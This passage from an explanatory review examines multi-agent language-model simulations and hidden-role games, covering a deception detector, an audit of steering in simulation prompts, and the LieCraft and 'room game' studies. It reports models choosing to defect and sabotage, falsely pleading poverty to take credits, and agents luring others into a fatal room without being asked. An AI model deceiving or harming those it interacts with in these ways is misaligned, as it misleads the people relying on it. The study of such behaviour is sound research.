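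The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on 20 Avalon games between people, where most of the advantage from training disappeared. The best of the trained versions named the two evil players and no one else in 35% of games. The untrained model did so in 20% of games with the same prompt and 40% with a different one.

Every trained version did beat the untrained model when the researchers scored each round separately. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are right) with recall (the share of evil players found). The trained versions averaged between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 without training. But a detector that accused all five candidates in every round would have a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, which gives

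F1 = (2 × 0.4 × 1) / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.57

The trained versions improved mainly by finding more of the evil players, and also accused more people per round. The training dialogue may be part of the difficulty. The researchers say it may lack the hesitations, changes of subject and emotional cues of human deception. GPT-5.2 wrote most of it, so the detector may have learned to recognise the way GPT-5.2 writes dialogue for liars.

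## How much of the behaviour was scripted

The liars in *AVCORP* followed a script its researchers wrote. Most simulations leave the agents more freedom, and the papers about them often call the results emergent. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a systematic audit of social simulations with language models, examined how well supported such claims are. It covers 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

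### An audit of 576 simulations

The audit takes its name from the initials of six principles:

- Profile: the agents differ in background, character or values.
- Interaction: they respond to what other agents say or do, and not just to statistics from the researchers.
- Memory: they carry experience over from one round to the next.
- Minimal control: the instructions don't push them towards the result the researchers are looking for.
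- Unawareness: they can't tell which experiment they are in.
- Realism: the researchers compare the outcome with data on real people.

Six recent models checked the prompts from each study for awareness (whether the model could name the experiment) and control (whether instructions steered the agents). A study failed a test if at least three of the six models found a problem.

Of the studies, 91.1% broke at least one of the six principles and only 14 met them all. The models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases and classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering the agents towards the outcome. The table shows the share of studies that met each principle, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

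| Principle | All studies | Social deduction games | Open-ended societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Interaction | 92.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory | 83.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimal control | 46.7% | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | 37.7% | 6.7% | 87.5% |
| Realism | 36.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

The last two columns rest on very few studies. The audit lists 18 studies of social deduction games and 10 of open-ended societies, but the percentages for control and awareness imply that the auditors could score only 15 of the game studies and 8 of the society studies. If so, two game studies passed on control and one on awareness, while three society studies passed on control and seven on awareness. A different verdict on one society study would change the percentage in its column by 12.5 percentage points.

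The difference in awareness still makes sense, because a Werewolf prompt has to explain the rules and a model can recognise the game from them, while a town prompt isn't based on a famous experiment. The open-ended studies scored zero for realism because none of them compared its simulated society with data on people. Smallville, one of the audit's examples of an open-ended study, compared its agents with humans only on interview answers, not on the party or the gossip.

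The verdicts on control depend heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of all the prompts and 0% of those for social deduction games, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73% and 47%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, partly because the models often misclassified ordinary personality traits as steering. The figure of 50.6% is therefore a rough estimate. A pass or fail also does not show whether researchers planted, instructed or offered a behaviour.

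### One instruction and the spread of fake news

The auditors repeated five published experiments after correcting the flaws they found. The clearest case is a 2024 fake-news simulation by Liu and colleagues, because the correction involved only one instruction.

The auditors' simulation had 30 GPT-3.5 agents with different ages and personalities, and two of them started with a false news story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, updated its memory and declared whether it believed the story. The original prompt contained the sentence "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency", and an instruction to favour information that fitted the agent's existing beliefs. The auditors ran the simulation with this passage, without it, and with an instruction to do the opposite. They tested six false stories, running each one three times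 with each version of the prompt.

On average, 56% of the agents believed the story at the end with the original passage, compared with 33% without it. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the gap shrank to 16 points. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and endorsed the story, while those without it often reasoned that the story needed independent verification. When the story was about science, every agent disbelieved it within five rounds in nearly all the runs without the instruction.

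It is a little odd that the instruction increased belief in the story, since most agents had no prior belief in it and clinging to their existing views should have protected them. They may have taken the mention of human bias as a cue to play gullible people. The instruction accounted for about two-fifths of the believers. A reader of the headline result would have attributed those believers to social influence.

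The audit's abstract says that reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" in such repeats. That is too strong for these five, most of which shrank:

- In a telephone game, messages changed faster when the prompt no longer asked agents to pass them on accurately.
- In a test of conformity, agents switched to their peers' answer less often when they had to learn it through conversation instead of from a list.
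- In a test of social balance, which predicts that people side with their friends against their friends' enemies, the share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%.
- In a test of network growth, some agents still became far more popular than most, even though newcomers could no longer see how many friends each agent had.

The auditors chose to repeat five experiments that broke their principles, so the repeats don't show how many of the 576 results would weaken. None of the five involved a town or a hidden-role game.

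### Does it matter that players recognise the game?

The audit applies to claims about human society. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies that test only whether a particular group of machines behaves in a certain way. Players can therefore know they are playing Werewolf without undermining a study of whether models can bluff. Most of the hidden-role studies described earlier are of this kind, so the 6.7% figure for awareness is weak evidence against them.

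The exemption doesn't apply to all of these studies' claims. If a paper calls a behaviour emergent, it matters whether the prompt requested it, even if the paper makes no claims about people. Yuzhuang Xu's team, for instance, described camouflage in Werewolf as not preprogrammed, although their question lists included hints of it. Whether the model knows it is in a game also matters when researchers want to know how it tends to behave, since it may lie freely in a game but seldom elsewhere.

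### LieCraft: choosing the deceptive role

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) studied models' inclinations in *LieCraft* by letting them choose their side. Five players play three missions, and before each mission every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Only defectors learn what the others chose.

A mission has up to five events. In each event, the players pass round a hand of six cards and each plays one, which may help or harm the mission. The game shuffles the played cards before revealing them, so nobody knows for certain who played what. The players then talk and vote on whether to continue. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone by majority vote. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if the cooperators don't catch any of them. Bad luck will produce three harmful cards in about 9% of missions even with five cooperators playing as well as possible, so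 a lone defector can sometimes pass off sabotage as bad luck.

The game has the same rules in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital, an insurance company, a financial crisis and a police force. In the hospital, for example, players choose between fair triage and a covert system that favours certain patients. Olson and colleagues ran over 1,000 games with 12 models, each playing at least 30 games in every setting. The table shows how often six of the models chose to defect.

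| Model | All ten settings | Fantasy | Finance | Hospital | Insurance | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 24% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 29% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 57% | 61% | 16% | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 88% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 13% |
| Gemma3-27B | 47% | 15% | 85% | 64% | 0% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 87% | 87% | 71% | 77% | 78% |

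The other six models averaged between 11% and 31%. Olson and colleagues conclude that all 12 are willing to act unethically, but this overstates the evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About nine-tenths of its defections came from the fantasy quest and a crime setting in which the moral roles seem reversed, so that the defector helps the police.

In the terms used here, the defector's role was offered. The rules described it, players aimed to score points, and Olson and colleagues made defecting earn more points on average to compensate for its risk. Once a model had chosen the role, it lied much as a werewolf player does. The study therefore measures how readily models take up a deceptive role when the rules offer and reward it. It tested models from 2025 or earlier.

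The room game of Casey and colleagues has no deceptive role to choose, but its prompt isn't entirely neutral, because the informed agent learns which room is the death room from a message marked as private. Some agents seem to have treated this as an order to keep quiet. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned that revealing its knowledge could be "against rules", and in a variant of the game Claude Opus 5 started with "Do not reveal private info." Agents may therefore have stayed silent partly out of obedience. That doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent, since it could have kept the information private without doing so.

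### The cases compared

The next table applies the four labels to the main behaviours from the towns and games. Many of them need more than one label.

| Case | Behaviour | Source | More than one run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Daily routines | Instructed | Yes |
| Smallville | Valentine's Day party | Planted, though turnout depended on the group | Yes, including three ordinary reruns |
| Smallville | Maria invites Klaus | Probably unrequested, but the crush was planted | Not reported |
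| Project Sid | Agents spread across jobs | Goals and map instructed, spread unrequested | Yes |
| Project Sid | Votes on taxes | Instructed | Yes |
| Project Sid | Spread of a religion | Planted, with preaching instructed | No |
| Project Sid | Torches for lost villagers | Unrequested | No |
| Energy Society | Donations | Offered, and nearly instructed by the cooperative goal | Yes |
| Emergence World | Punching, theft and arson | Offered, with fighting instructed for Anchor | Several towns, one published run each |
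| Emergence World | False claims to have no credits | Mostly unrequested | Four towns, one published run each |
| Emergence World | Preparations for Lux | Unrequested | No |
| Werewolf | Denying one's role | Instructed | Yes |
| Werewolf | Sacrificing a partner | Unclear, since Foaster's write-up omits the prompts | Yes |
| Avalon | Choosing players with good reputations | Notes instructed, preference unrequested | No, one series of games |
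| Avalon | Passing early missions to gain trust | Unrequested in Ellawela's games | Yes |
| Among Us | False alibis | Instructed, and sometimes offered | Yes |
| Among Us | Faking tasks | Usually offered | Yes |
| Agent Island | Pacts | Private talks required, pacts unrequested | Details from one game |
| Room game | Luring others into the death room | Unrequested | Yes |
| LieCraft | Choosing to defect | Offered | Yes |

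The torches and the preparations for Lux are among the most memorable entries, but each comes from a single run. A long run with many agents gives them thousands of chances to do something odd, and researchers naturally write about the oddest result. False claims of poverty, early cooperation in Avalon and luring in the room game are less colourful, but they have happened repeatedly without anyone asking for them.

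### Stories and strategy guides in the training data

A behaviour that is absent from the prompt may still come from the training data. Love stories in that data could partly explain why Maria invited Klaus, and board-game guides could partly explain why agents passed early missions in Avalon.

If researchers claim that agents invented an institution, evidence that the agents copied it refutes the claim. That evidence matters much less for predicting what agents will do together, because an agent that learned from a novel to plead poverty will still use that tactic to take its neighbour's credits.

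The objection applies to groups as well as individuals. Barrie and Törnberg argued in 2025, much as van Duijn and colleagues do, that emergent behaviour in groups of language models can't be distinguished from the effects of leaked training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that contamination is an important problem but denies that it explains the core results of the criticised research. The collective biases in the naming game partly support that denial, because it is hard to see how a model could have copied them from its training data.

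In other experiments, recognition clearly can affect the outcome. The original prompts for the social balance test stated who liked whom, then asked each agent whether its new opinion of another would be positive or negative. Agents often cited balance theory in their reasoning before choosing. In the auditors' version, agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, and an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically kept both. The auditors changed several things at once, including how they measured opinions. Judging by their intermediate versions, varied personalities account for about 14 points of the 26-point drop, and hiding the purpose of the experiment accounts for most of the rest.

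An unfamiliar game makes recall less useful. Olson and colleagues invented LieCraft partly because so many guides to games such as Among Us and Avalon are available online. But LieCraft, like Avalon, has missions, a rotating leader and secret cards, so much of it would resemble what a model had learned about Avalon in training.

The differences between settings are a better clue to scripting. Under the same rules, Gemma3-27B almost never defected at the insurance company but defected 88% of the time in the police force. Qwen2.5 defected 88% of the time in the fantasy quest but only 5% at the insurance company. A player that cared only about points would ignore the setting, so these models were probably responding in part to the story they seemed to be in. Moral judgement could also produce differences between settings, but it doesn't easily explain why Gemma3-27B would defect in the police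 force and not at the insurance company.

Some models also showed signs of reasoning about the rules. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which role is better, and most of the open models hardly reacted when Olson and colleagues did this. Some did change their choices when only the reward for catching a defector increased, a change that does affect the risk.

The room game also suggests that the behaviour wasn't simply scripted. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved deceptively in 90% of its ordinary runs but in none when every agent knew that one of them was informed. An agent reciting a fixed script about keeping secrets wouldn't adapt like this. However, most models hardly changed their behaviour when the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5 responded substantially, with its rate of deception falling from 100% to 76%. Casey and colleagues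 speculate that models learn how deception works from human text, and that later training with rewards may encourage deception when it earns more reward. If they are right, removing every strategy guide from the training data wouldn't eliminate the behaviour.

Models trained only on historical texts could help separate these explanations. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using them for social simulations because their training data can't include accounts of experiments from later decades. One example is Talkie-13B, a "vintage" model whose training data stops at about 1930. That data couldn't include a guide to Werewolf or Avalon, so if the model let early missions succeed in order to gain trust, it wouldn't be copying one, although it might be drawing on an old spy novel. If it didn't use this tactic, the result would be harder to interpret, because such a small model might just play badly.
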